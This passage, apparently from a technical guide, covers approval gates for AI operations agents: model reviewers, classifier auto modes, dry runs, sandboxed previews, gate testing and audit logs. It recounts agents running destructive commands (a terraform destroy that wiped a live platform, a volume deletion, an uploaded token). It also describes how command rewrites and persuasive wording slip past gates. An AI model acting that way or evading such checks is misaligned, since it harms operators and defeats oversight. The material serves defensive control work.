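A reviewer could score well on most of these tests by learning that deletions and data transfers look dangerous. That isn't enough in operations, where a deployment that was allowed on Monday may be forbidden on Tuesday because somebody has withdrawn permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers can tell such cases apart.

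They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation in four contexts. In two contexts the evidence permits the operation, and in the other two it doesn't, for example because an approval covers another service or has been revoked. Three security specialists labelled the 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on 186. If a reviewer approved a call, a test system carried it out. Jing and colleagues kept 40 scenarios for the test, which gave 80 permitted and 80 forbidden cases. These are six of the eight reviewers they compared:

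| Reviewer | Permitted operations that ran, of 80 | Forbidden operations that ran, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 | 6 |
| Granite Guardian | 69 | 17 |
| Nemotron | 76 | 58 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 72 |

Jing and colleagues included Qwen3Guard, which classifies text as harmful or harmless, as a control. A request to deploy a build contains no harmful text, so Qwen3Guard approved nearly everything. The two perfect scores show that a model can follow authorisation when it has all the evidence. Three of the eight reviewers, including the small Qwen3.5-9B, also made no mistakes on the 24 cases about software operations, such as limits on how many users a new release may reach.

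Some blocks came from formatting failures rather than the model's judgement. When Qwen3.5-9B had to set out its findings in a structured format, 125 of its 160 answers were unreadable, and the test system blocked those calls by default. No forbidden operation ran, but the model itself denied only 22 of the 80, and only 10 of the 80 permitted operations ran. After the researchers forced the output into a valid format, 71 permitted operations ran and still no forbidden ones. In three later runs with more random output, the repaired version let through between 0 and 6 forbidden operations.

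A team that counts blocked calls should therefore count unusable answers separately. Both commercial products make this possible. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, and Claude Code blocks a call when the classifier returns no verdict but leaves that call off the list of denied actions.

Jing and colleagues also tried adding a second reviewer and requiring both reviewers to approve. They used 1,215 requests from public examples for two authorisation engines, including Cedar, the rule language in Amazon's AgentCore.

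| Reviewers | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Permitted requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |

An extra reviewer is worth having if it is much better than the existing one. Adding Safeguard to the strongest model prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests. Adding the strongest model to the weakest prevented 260 wrong approvals and blocked only 8 permitted requests.

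The authorisation engines supplied the correct answers for these 1,215 requests, so fixed code gets them all right by definition, and far faster than a model. This is another reason for the shop to check its recorded approvals with code.

The study didn't include Anthropic's or OpenAI's reviewer. It also gave each model complete, accurate evidence for a single decision. An operations agent's reviewer may instead have to work out from a long conversation whether anyone gave approval, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes on that task.

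### Approved commands with hidden effects

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases closer to operations work in which Claude Code's auto mode let a command run that did more than the user knew. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project to a staging directory with a particular tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database migration command also dropped three tables.

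In both cases the user had asked for exactly that command, so there was no misunderstanding of consent for the classifier to correct. The harm occurred inside a program that the command started, where a hook would probably have missed it too.

These two selected examples don't give a miss rate for infrastructure. The large samples behind the vendors' figures come from coding, where mistakes are usually easier to undo. Anthropic wrote in March that its classifier is no "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It gave similar advice in August, when it made the mode the default for most paying customers.

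### Combining fixed checks with a model reviewer

A gate that uses both fixed rules and a reviewing model should apply its denials first, then its ask rules, then its narrow allowances, and leave the rest to the model. The model must not be able to override a denial. According to Vorwerck, engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use Claude Code in roughly this way, denying the most dangerous commands outright and letting the classifier judge the rest.

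The order affects the gate's miss rate. Let *d* be the share of harmful calls that the deny rules stop, *a* the share of the remaining ones that match an allow rule, and *m* the model's miss rate on the calls it reviews. Leaving aside calls that go to a person, the share of harmful calls that get through is

(1 − *d*) × (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m*)

Suppose the deny rules stop half of the harmful calls, the allow rules wrongly match a tenth of the rest, and the model misses 17 per cent of the harmful calls it reviews. The gate then misses 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.17), or about 13 per cent of all harmful calls. If the model could also lift denials and made mistakes at the same rate there, another 0.5 × 0.17 would get through, bringing the total to about 21 per cent. If the allow rules were widened to match half of the harmful calls that the deny rules missed, the total would be about 29 per cent, even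 if nobody could lift denials. Claude Code's practice of setting aside broad allow rules is therefore worth copying.

Letting a model lift denials adds a further risk, because an attacker who finds wording that persuades it can reuse that wording. A deny rule doesn't have this weakness because it applies however a request is worded.

Changes under the narrow allowances skip the model's review because it would add little. In the earlier example, two of the 960 changes a month that the shop lets run without an engineer were harmful. At the March error rates, the model would stop one or both of the harmful changes and wrongly block about four good ones. A blocked restart leaves the fault in place, and the harmful changes in this group are small, so the fixed check on restarts is enough.

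| Step | Calls in the shop's production environment | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Delete a volume, grant a role, drop a column | The rule refuses, and nothing later can reverse it |
| Ask | Roll back a release, add a column, change web-1, set fewer than 4 or more than 12 servers | The engineer |
| Allow | Read approved logs, restart other servers, set 4 to 12 servers | Fixed checks |
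| Everything else | Clear the page cache, or any other call nobody has listed | The model may refuse; if it doesn't, the engineer decides |

The shop doesn't let the second model approve unlisted production calls by itself. Nobody has yet decided how much damage such a call could do, so the model would have to judge both the possible damage and the engineer's intentions. It can still refuse plainly bad calls, which saves the engineer some approval requests. If she thinks a refusal was wrong, she can approve that exact call once, as in Codex.

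The model can approve unlisted calls in staging, where it saves the most work. An agent looking for a fault there may run dozens of commands that no list covers, and mistakes there do little harm. The deny rules still apply. Engineers can also check the record of the model's decisions in staging before they trust it with anything in production.

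## Seeing the effect first and keeping a way to undo it

Engineers, fixed checks and model reviewers judge a command mainly by its text, but the same text can have very different effects. In *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and then rebuilds a program. A separate file, the Makefile, determines what the command deletes. In one of their two projects, the command deletes only files that the build can recreate, while in the other it deletes the source code and its history.

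Infrastructure commands have the same problem. HashiCorp's Terraform creates cloud resources from text files and records them in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes whatever that file lists. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), Alexey Grigorev describes Claude Code deleting his live course platform with this command. He had moved to a new laptop without the state file, so Terraform began creating duplicates of existing resources. While the agent was removing the duplicates, Grigorev copied an archive from his old laptop. The agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with the one for the live platform, and then ran `terraform destroy`.

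Grigorev let the command run because it seemed logical for Terraform to remove what Terraform had created. He hadn't noticed that the state file had changed. The command deleted the database, the network and the automatic backups.

### Dry runs and saved plans

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* explains that the Kubernetes option `--dry-run=server` sends the request through admission control, fills in default values and validates the result, but stores nothing. The shop's Kyverno rules would therefore apply during a dry run too. The related command `kubectl diff` shows which fields would change.

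A dry run can still cause real changes if a program that takes part in admission control has side effects, such as creating a record in another system. When it introduced dry runs, the Kubernetes project (2019) told the developers of such programs to remove these side effects. A dry run also checks only the definition Kubernetes would store, so a workload can pass even if its image doesn't exist, because Kubernetes fetches the image only when it starts the program.

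`terraform plan -out` saves Terraform's preview as a plan file, `terraform show` displays it, and `terraform apply` with the file's name carries out its steps. Without a file, `terraform apply` makes a new plan. If an engineer reads a plan at 14:00 and the agent runs `terraform apply -auto-approve` at 14:20, Terraform may make changes she never saw. Applying the saved plan she read prevents this, much as a fingerprint ties an approval to one call.

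Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, it checks this by comparing a serial number in the two versions of the state file. The comparison doesn't cover live resources, so Terraform still treats the plan as current if somebody has changed a server by hand without updating the state file.

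A saved plan doesn't guarantee that a person has approved the change. Terraform treats passing the plan file as approval and applies it without prompting for confirmation, even if the plan deletes resources, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. An agent that can both write and apply plans can therefore approve its own. HashiCorp's hosted service applies a saved plan only after somebody confirms it, according to *Run modes and options*. At the shop, the gate would hold the credential and apply only the plan file that an engineer had approved.

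A destroy plan would have listed Grigorev's live database among the resources to delete. He might well have noticed it, since he had stopped an earlier command after seeing an unexpectedly long list of new resources. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself, which is suggest mode.

### Nirmata's Remediator and pull requests

A pull request lets a person review a change before it reaches the live system. Nirmata, which sells products built around Kyverno, uses this in an agent that fixes violations of Kyverno rules. Nirmata's *Introducing the Remediator Agent* (2026) sets out the steps:

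1. Kyverno reports that a resource in the cluster breaks a rule.
2. The agent finds the file in the Git repository that defines the resource.
3. It writes a fix and opens a pull request, with an explanation of the likely effect and a confidence score.
4. A person reviews the pull request and merges it.
5. A separate program, Argo CD or Flux, applies the merged file to the cluster.

The agent never changes the live cluster directly, so an error in its reasoning produces only a bad proposal. Its permissions enforce suggest mode, but only if the agent can't merge its own pull requests. Nirmata's *GitHub App Permissions* lists merging among the things its app may do. GitHub's branch protection can require approval before a merge, but if a team leaves that setting off, the agent can change production through the repository.

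On GitHub, the Remediator also tests whether its fix is valid and satisfies the rule. These checks are advisory, according to Nirmata's *Configuration*, so a reviewer can merge a fix that failed both. *kubemend*, a small open-source agent, can open a draft pull request only after its change passes a set of checks, including one for effects outside the incident. The agent's cluster credentials are read-only.

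In its developer's tests, *kubemend* passed 29 of 30 runs across six ordinary faults and all three runs with an instruction planted in the logs. The developer wrote the scenarios and says the program is not ready for production.

### Running the command before approving it

A pull request shows changes to files, but not what a script will do when it runs. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command the agent proposes in a copy that it can discard. Each task has its own container with the network switched off. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command once and records its system calls. It withholds the output from the agent until a second model has made a decision.

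The second model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and a report of the command's effects. The report covers changed files, attempted connections, output, and any passwords or keys the command read. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

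The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable-looking request carelessly causes harm. The second, YoloFS-Ext, which they adapted from earlier work, has 102 tasks in which the requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these is paired with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

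| System | SABER tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext tasks safely completed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE, mainly fixed rules | 15.0% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
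| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers ran Claude Code's auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so its row doesn't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. Caper used the same two models, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. YoloFS-Ext suits Caper unusually well, because the harm is always in a local file and never in the command's text. SABER is the harder test, and on its data-destruction tasks Caper did no better than auto mode, with a harm rate of 14.3 per cent against 13.0.

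A further experiment gave the same reviewing model different evidence on YoloFS-Ext.

| Evidence besides the conversation and command | Tasks harmed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With only a prediction, the reviewer stopped most of the harm but also blocked most of the harmless counterparts. Seeing the actual effects let it distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. But evidence of harm helps only if the reviewer recognises it. With a weaker reviewer, observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9 to 4.9 per cent but raised the share of harmed tasks from 25.5 to 33.3 per cent.

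The timing of the review matters too. YoloFS lets the agent see what changed and undo it. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks in which it undid nothing.

Caper added about half a second to each allowed command, on top of about three seconds for the model's decision. Its report describes only one run, and a program could behave differently the next time. An attacker could also write a program that detects the container and waits, but neither set of tasks included such an attacker.

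### Actions that can't run in a copy

Most of the shop's repairs are requests to the cloud provider. Caper's container has no network access, so a command to delete a volume held by the provider would appear as a failed connection. If the container did have access, the provider would delete the volume before the reviewer had read the report. Wu and colleagues suggest sending these requests to a stand-in that records each one and returns an invented reply. The reviewer would then see the request but not its consequences.

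Other kinds of preview are available for some of these actions.

| Action | What a preview can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the web service | Which servers will restart | Whether they will come back healthy |
| Change the number of web servers | The old and new numbers | Whether the remaining servers can carry the load |
| Change a database schema | The result on a restored copy | How the change affects live traffic |
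| Grant an access role | The role and its new holder | What the holder will do with it |
| Delete a storage volume | The volume's name and connections | Whether anybody still needs its contents |

A team that tests its backups already has a copy of its database for trying out schema changes. After his incident, Grigorev set up a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a query to check that it works. The shop could run each migration on this copy first, with outside connections blocked so the copy can't email real customers.

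Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo payments or messages to customers. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found that few systems can undo such effects. Bindschaedler labels each repair action as restartable, reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and leaves irreversible actions out of the agent's standard set. A compensatable action needs its own repair step, such as sending traffic back to a server after draining it. A reversible action can still do harm before someone reverses it.

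### The PocketOS recovery and delayed deletion

Delaying a deletion leaves time to undo it, but Railway's delay didn't yet cover the request that deleted PocketOS's volume. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that on 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used.

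In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong production volume through the same API. This customer got a different answer from Railway, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee said the deletion was permanent and didn't mention Railway's off-site copies. Customers can't plan around a recovery that depends on copies they can't see or restore themselves. Grigorev was in the same position until AWS found a backup that didn't appear in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

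Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now also covers volume deletions through the API. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. Railway's *Backups* still lists as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all backups, so customers need a copy elsewhere.

A delay protects against a deletion only if somebody notices it in time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday. Car rental firms noticed on Saturday morning, but it might take until the end of the month for anyone to notice that the shop's old invoices were gone.

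The delay also doesn't prevent an outage if the service loses access to its data immediately. It doesn't protect against an agent that connects to the database and drops a table, or one that overwrites good data with bad. And if the agent's credential can cancel the delay or delete the backups separately, the agent can still do the same damage with two calls instead of one. The shop should keep at least one backup in an account that the agent can't reach.

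### One rollback at the shop

After a change runs, the gate has to verify that it worked. It should read the resulting state from the live system, as it does for its other checks, because a reply of "success" can be wrong. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer reports that both the API and the command line confirmed a deletion while the volume was still there.

Suppose the engineer approves the rollback from release 214 to release 213 at 14:10, when 9 per cent of checkouts are failing. The gate carries it out in steps, starting with one server.

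| Time | Step | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | Record the release and error rate on all six servers | All six run release 214 |
| 14:11 | Move web-2 to release 213 | It passes its health check within a minute |
| 14:13 | Count failures in web-2's first 50 checkouts | None |
| 14:14 | Move the other five, one at a time | The other servers stay healthy |
| 14:18 | Read the release number from every server | All six run release 213 |
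| 14:28 | Measure checkout errors since 14:18 | Below 1 per cent |

If release 213 had the same 9 per cent failure rate, the chance that all 50 checkouts would succeed is 0.91⁵⁰, or about 0.9 per cent. With only 10 checkouts it would be 39 per cent, so the gate has to wait longer on a quiet night. The test will also stop some good rollbacks. At the shop's normal failure rate of 0.2 per cent, at least one of 50 checkouts fails about 10 per cent of the time. The engineer can then look at the failure and decide whether to continue.

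The final measurement starts at 14:18 because earlier errors came partly from release 214. Elastic's sample workflow runs its check immediately after the action and counts errors from the previous five minutes. In a real incident, most of that window would fall before the repair, so a successful repair could look like a failure. The gate also needs a minimum number of checkouts here, since no errors could mean no customers are getting through.

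The gate's response depends on which condition failed. If web-2 doesn't start on release 213, the gate puts release 214 back on it, because a server that completes 91 per cent of checkouts is better than none. If web-2 starts but checkouts keep failing, the release probably isn't the cause, so the gate stops and pages the engineer. If a later server fails, the gate also stops and leaves the servers already moved to release 213 as they are. The approval request has to list the possible return to release 214, or the gate would need a second approval in the middle of the repair.

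*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a network-operations agent that follows a simpler rule. It saves a device's configuration before each change and restores it automatically if verification fails or health measurements cross a threshold. This suits changes to a device that was working beforehand. When the change is itself a rollback, the saved state is the faulty release, so restoring it everywhere would bring back the failed checkouts. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, found that the evidence for making agents' actions reversible comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

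The gate writes the record of the repair and stores it where the agent can't edit it. The record contains the approved call, the approver, the release on each server before and after, the time and result of every step, and any skipped steps. It also lists the checkouts that failed between 14:02, when release 214 went live, and 14:18. The rollback doesn't complete those orders, so someone on staff has to check whether any customers paid for an order the shop never recorded.

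## Testing the gate and moving actions between modes

Any part of the shop's gate may contain a mistake, but engineers can find many mistakes before the agent changes anything. They first test individual rules, then the whole policy on old calls, then the live route to production, and finally the gate's decisions on new incidents.

### Testing one rule at a time

A unit test gives a rule an invented call and compares the verdict with the one the rule's author intended. In OpenAI's Codex, `codex execpolicy check` reports the strictest verdict for a given command and the rules that matched it. For the shop's limits on the number of web servers, the values to test are 3, 4, 12 and 13, because mistakes usually occur at the limits.

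A test can also pass for the wrong reason. Wei Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a monitor that scans an agent's messages to users for invented content. Wu tested it by disabling each rule in turn and checking that the monitor then missed the incident that had prompted the rule. Kubernaut's confidence threshold would have failed this test because it was unused.

At the shop, removing the ask rule for web-1 would let a restart of web-1 run, but removing the ask rule for fewer than 4 servers wouldn't change the verdict, because the default is also ask. A test that checks only the verdict would still pass if that second rule contained a typo, so the test should also check which rule matched.

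Rules that match command text also need to be tested on different ways of writing the same action. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, tested their company's gate on 59 rewritten commands. It recognised all 35 that wrapped a dangerous command in another or chained it to a harmless one, but none of the 3 that downloaded a script, made it executable and ran it as separate steps. Its average recognition rate across eight rewriting techniques was 52 per cent.

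### Replaying past calls

A replay runs recorded calls through a draft policy without carrying them out. Styra's *Test Policies* describes a replay for Open Policy Agent, which runs policies written in Rego, the language Kubernaut uses. The replay estimates what share of past decisions the draft would change, and Styra considers a 1 per cent change much safer than a 90 per cent change. But even a 1 per cent change could include every request to delete a volume, so engineers should group the changed decisions by action and read them. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* documents a similar function that returns a decision for each recorded agent tool call.

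The shop's restart check reads live state, so a replay needs the number of healthy servers at the time of each call. The replay also needs harmful calls, which an ordinary month may not contain. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour could supply such cases. It includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster and another that attempted migrations on a production database. The shop could add the PocketOS deletion to its own collection of harmful calls.

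Whoever writes the rules should not see all of these cases beforehand. Wu derived fixed rules from past incidents, and they caught all six known cases in his test set but none of the four with new patterns.

### Sending requests that the gate should refuse

Unit tests and replays don't show whether live calls reach the gate. At one point Wu's monitor had no effect although it was supposedly in force. The shop can catch such a fault by creating an empty volume and having the agent request its deletion. If every safeguard fails, the shop loses only that volume. The engineers should repeat the request by every route they can think of, including a script and a child agent.

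Engineers also need to know whether the gate or the cloud provider refused the request. The agent's credential has no permission to delete volumes, so the provider would refuse even if the gate's deny rule were broken. The gate's log should show that the deny rule matched. To test the permission separately, an engineer can send the request straight to the provider with the agent's credential.

The same session can test how the gate fails. The engineers shut down the gate and check that changes stop too, let an approval request expire unanswered, and alter an argument after approval.

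### Recording verdicts while people make the changes

In the last test, called shadow mode, the agent has read-only credentials. It proposes changes during real incidents, and the gate records its verdict on each proposal, but an engineer decides what to do and makes any changes herself. The team can then compare the engineer's decisions with the gate's verdicts.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a different trial, in which the agent keeps working under the existing policies while AgentCore only logs what a new policy would decide. AgentCore counts the requests whose outcome the new policy would have changed. According to AWS, if that count stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. But the count would also stay at zero if the new rule never matched anything, for example because of a misspelt tool name.

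AgentCore also has a `LOG_ONLY` setting for the whole policy engine. With that setting, no policy can stop a call, even one marked as active. An administrator who confuses the two settings could remove every restriction from an agent that can change production.

People who build a gate usually want it to pass, so they should write down the pass criteria before they look at the results. Wu did this for a 26-day trial. The first production run had already revealed a recurring false alarm, which he fixed. After he put the monitor into force, it flagged nothing for 12 days. Wu reported its precision as undefined, because a period without alerts doesn't show whether the monitor was right or would have missed a real fault.

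### Miss rate, false block rate and precision

Once someone has judged which actions were harmful, engineers can calculate the gate's miss rate, false block rate and precision (the share of its blocks that were correct).

Suppose an agent requests 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful, and the gate has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false block rate of 1 per cent.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
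|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable | About 100 | About 9,850 | 9,950 |
| Total | About 145 | About 9,855 | 10,000 |

Of the 145 actions the gate blocked, 45 were harmful, so its precision is 31 per cent. An engineer who investigates the blocks may want to loosen the rules because more than two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, even though the gate stopped nine in ten harmful actions and only one in a hundred acceptable ones.

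Precision depends on how common harmful actions are. The same gate would have a precision of 83 per cent if 500 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, but only 4 per cent if 5 were. Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful cases than production does, so precision measured on them is too high. Low precision can also come from a bad rule, as with the airline agent's baggage check. The false block rate helps to distinguish a bad rule from a low rate of harmful actions.

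The miss rate is harder to measure than precision. Engineers can check all 145 blocks, but the 5 missed actions are somewhere among the 9,855 that ran. A random sample of 200 of those would have about a 10 per cent chance of including a missed action. The shop therefore has to measure the miss rate on calls it already knows are harmful. If the gate stops 45 of 50 such calls, the 95 per cent interval for its miss rate runs from about 3 to 22 per cent.

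*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses the same method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to bound the failure rate of tools such as a detector of personal data. The method requires representative cases and independent trials. The bound doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker who can choose the inputs will look for ones that fail.

A count of blocks is not enough to calculate any of the three rates. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code's auto mode denied at least one action in about 10 per cent of one Gusto team's sessions, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective, but a gate that blocked calls at random could produce the same figure.

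### How little a clean record proves

Suppose each restart has the same chance, ε, of doing harm, independently of the others. The chance that *n* restarts all go well is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean restarts, the true failure rate could still be 3 per cent, and after 300 it could be 1 per cent. An agent that failed 3 per cent of the time would get through 100 restarts without a failure about once in twenty tries.

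Taneja and Weber use the exact formula to criticise gates that stop requiring approval after ten clean approvals, because ten successes can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9 per cent. They acknowledge that their own product still uses ten as its default.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same 3/*n* rule and recommends checking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If a restart interrupted twenty payments and nobody checked them, the shop would count the restart as clean.

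Microsoft advises Azure users to start in Review mode, spend two to four weeks watching what the agent recommends, and then switch a trigger to Autonomous if they consistently approve its proposals. This produces more evidence about actions the agent proposes more often. The table uses the shop's request rates and assumes every proposal was sound.

| Action | Requests a day | Upper bound after two weeks | Upper bound after four weeks |
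|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a server other than web-1 | 18 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Restart web-1 | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| Roll back a release | 1 | 19% | 10% |

Even if no rollback causes harm in a month, one in ten could still be harmful in the long run, because a month may include only a few rollbacks. A team should therefore set the length of the test in cases rather than weeks.

Even the restart figures are too optimistic, because several restarts in one incident share a diagnosis and can all be wrong together. If the 252 restarts in two weeks came from 84 incidents, it would be safer to count them as 84 trials, which gives a bound of 3.5 per cent.

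Microsoft's advice also applies to a whole trigger rather than to each action, so a team that has approved thirty restarts under one response plan could end up letting the agent roll back releases without approval too.

### Why a high approval rate is weak evidence

A high approval rate is weak evidence that an agent's proposals are safe. In Anthropic's study, testers rejected only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. If the shop's reviewers rejected harmful proposals at the same rate and approved every good one, they would approve 100 per cent of proposals when none were harmful and 98.6 per cent when a tenth were. Approval fatigue would bring the two figures even closer together.

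Good reviewers can also make an action look safer than it is. If an engineer rejects the bad restarts, the ones that run will have a clean record because of her review. Taneja and Weber point out that this record shows the failure rate with review, but the team needs to know the rate without it. They know of no way to work out that rate from a record of approved actions alone.

The shop can reduce this problem by judging every proposal, including the rejected ones. If engineers approve 250 restarts that go well and reject 2 that would have done harm, the agent made 2 harmful proposals in 252. The upper bound on its rate of harmful proposals is then about 2.5 per cent, twice what it would be if none of the 252 had been harmful.

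### Grounds for moving an action to auto mode

A team has better grounds for running an action in auto mode if it has verified the action's outcomes, kept its scope narrow and tested how to reverse it. Elastic includes these conditions in a four-stage scheme.

| Elastic's stage | Mode | Evidence that Elastic asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Observe | The agent only gathers evidence | Its searches find the right material |
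| 1. Recommend | Suggest | Its recommendations are accurate enough to review quickly |
| 2. Approve | Approve | The team has measured approval quality, execution success and rollbacks |
| 3. Automate narrowly | Auto, for one proven class of incident | The limits, verification and way back are still in force |

Elastic uses separate measures for whether an action ran and whether the service improved afterwards. The shop's 3:47 restart of web-3 would pass the first and fail the second, because the fault was in the database. Elastic also tells teams to count how often a response created a new problem.

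Elastic warns against removing approval after a handful of successful runs, but doesn't say how many would be enough. Evidence from other systems can't yet provide a number. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems that use language models for operations work and found only two that could make changes. Neither had been compared with an alternative in production. The paper counts a shadow trial as evidence that people use a system, and only a controlled comparison of recovery and adverse effects as evidence that it improves outcomes.

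The shop could run its own small experiment by requiring approval for a random selection of restarts over a month. The engineers could then compare how quickly the service recovered with and without approval. With about 540 restarts, they might see a difference in recovery time but would learn little about rare harm.

Refused calls should count in the decision too. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for operations agents, measures intervention risk as

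(*n*_out + *n*_forb) ÷ (*n*_exec + *n*_forb)

Here *n*_exec is the number of actions that ran, *n*_out the number of those outside the scope of the incident, and *n*_forb the number of forbidden actions that the agent attempted. If 97 actions ran, 2 of them out of scope, and the agent attempted 3 forbidden ones, the risk is 5 per cent. Forbidden attempts count even if the gate refused them all, because an agent that keeps trying to delete volumes isn't ready for more freedom.

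Some actions should always require approval, however good the record. Taneja and Weber's gate always requires it for 13 of its 33 classes of action, including deployments and changes to access rights. The shop's rule for deleting volumes follows the same reasoning, since a hundred correct deletions wouldn't make the next one reversible.

### Moving an action back to approve mode

The shop moves an action back to approve mode after any of these events:

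- **A new model version.** The record describes the old model, and the new one may diagnose the same alert differently.
- **A changed tool or permission.** A restart tool that gains an option to restart every server is a different tool, even if it keeps its name.
- **A missed harmful action.** One is enough, because it shows a gap in the gate that other calls may pass through.
- **A rise in blocks.** The cause may be an attack, a change in the agent or a faulty rule, and the engineers need to find out which.

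Code can detect the first two. When the engineers approve auto mode for restarts, the gate stores the versions of the model, the tool and the policy, together with the credential's permissions. If any of these has changed when a call arrives, the gate sends the call to a person for approval. A new release of the gate should also trigger this review. Taneja and Weber found that three faults had changed their gate's decisions on some commands between releases.

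The number of blocked actions varies by chance, so a threshold is needed to judge whether a rise matters. If the gate normally blocks two restarts a week, six or more in a week would happen by chance about once a year, so six is a reasonable threshold. A fall to zero may mean the gate has stopped working, so the shop sends it one harmless forbidden request every day and pages an engineer if the gate doesn't refuse it.

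Any engineer can move an action back immediately, but moving it forward requires the same review as a change to the shop's code. The agent's account can't move actions in either direction. The word "demote" may confuse teams that use AgentCore, because AWS uses it for returning a policy to `LOG_ONLY`, which loosens the gate.

### What the log must hold

An auditor needs to reconstruct why the gate allowed or refused a call as well as what happened afterwards. For the restart at 3:47 a.m., the record could look like this:

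| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed call | Restart web-3 |
| Reason for the work | A memory alert; no request from an engineer |
| Evidence the agent used | The memory readings and log lines it had read |
| State the gate read | 5 healthy servers, no release running, last restart 9 hours ago |
| Versions | The agent's model, the restart tool, the policy and the gate |
| Credential | The tool server's account and its permissions |
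| Verdict | Allow, with the name of the matching rule |
| Result | Web-3 healthy at 3:49; only two healthy servers left at 3:59 |

The auditor can rerun a fixed check from this record, but a model reviewer may answer differently the second time, so the log has to keep the model's input and original answer. If a person made the decision, Elastic asks for the exact input she submitted, and the shop also keeps the request as it appeared on her screen. The log should leave out passwords and customers' data because they would make it a target for theft.

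The gate should return a fixed code with each verdict, as well as a readable message. Taneja and Weber's gate returned only the message, so their measurement scripts identified the type of action from the message's wording. Rewording it could have changed their results even if the gate's decisions stayed the same.

Their gate also makes tampering with its records visible. Each record contains a fingerprint of its own contents, the previous record's fingerprint, and a signature made with a key the operator holds. Anyone who edits an old record breaks the chain. Deleting the newest records might leave a valid shorter chain, so the shop copies the latest fingerprint to another account every few minutes. These measures protect only existing records, so an agent that can switch off the gate can still act without leaving one.

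### The shop's restarts

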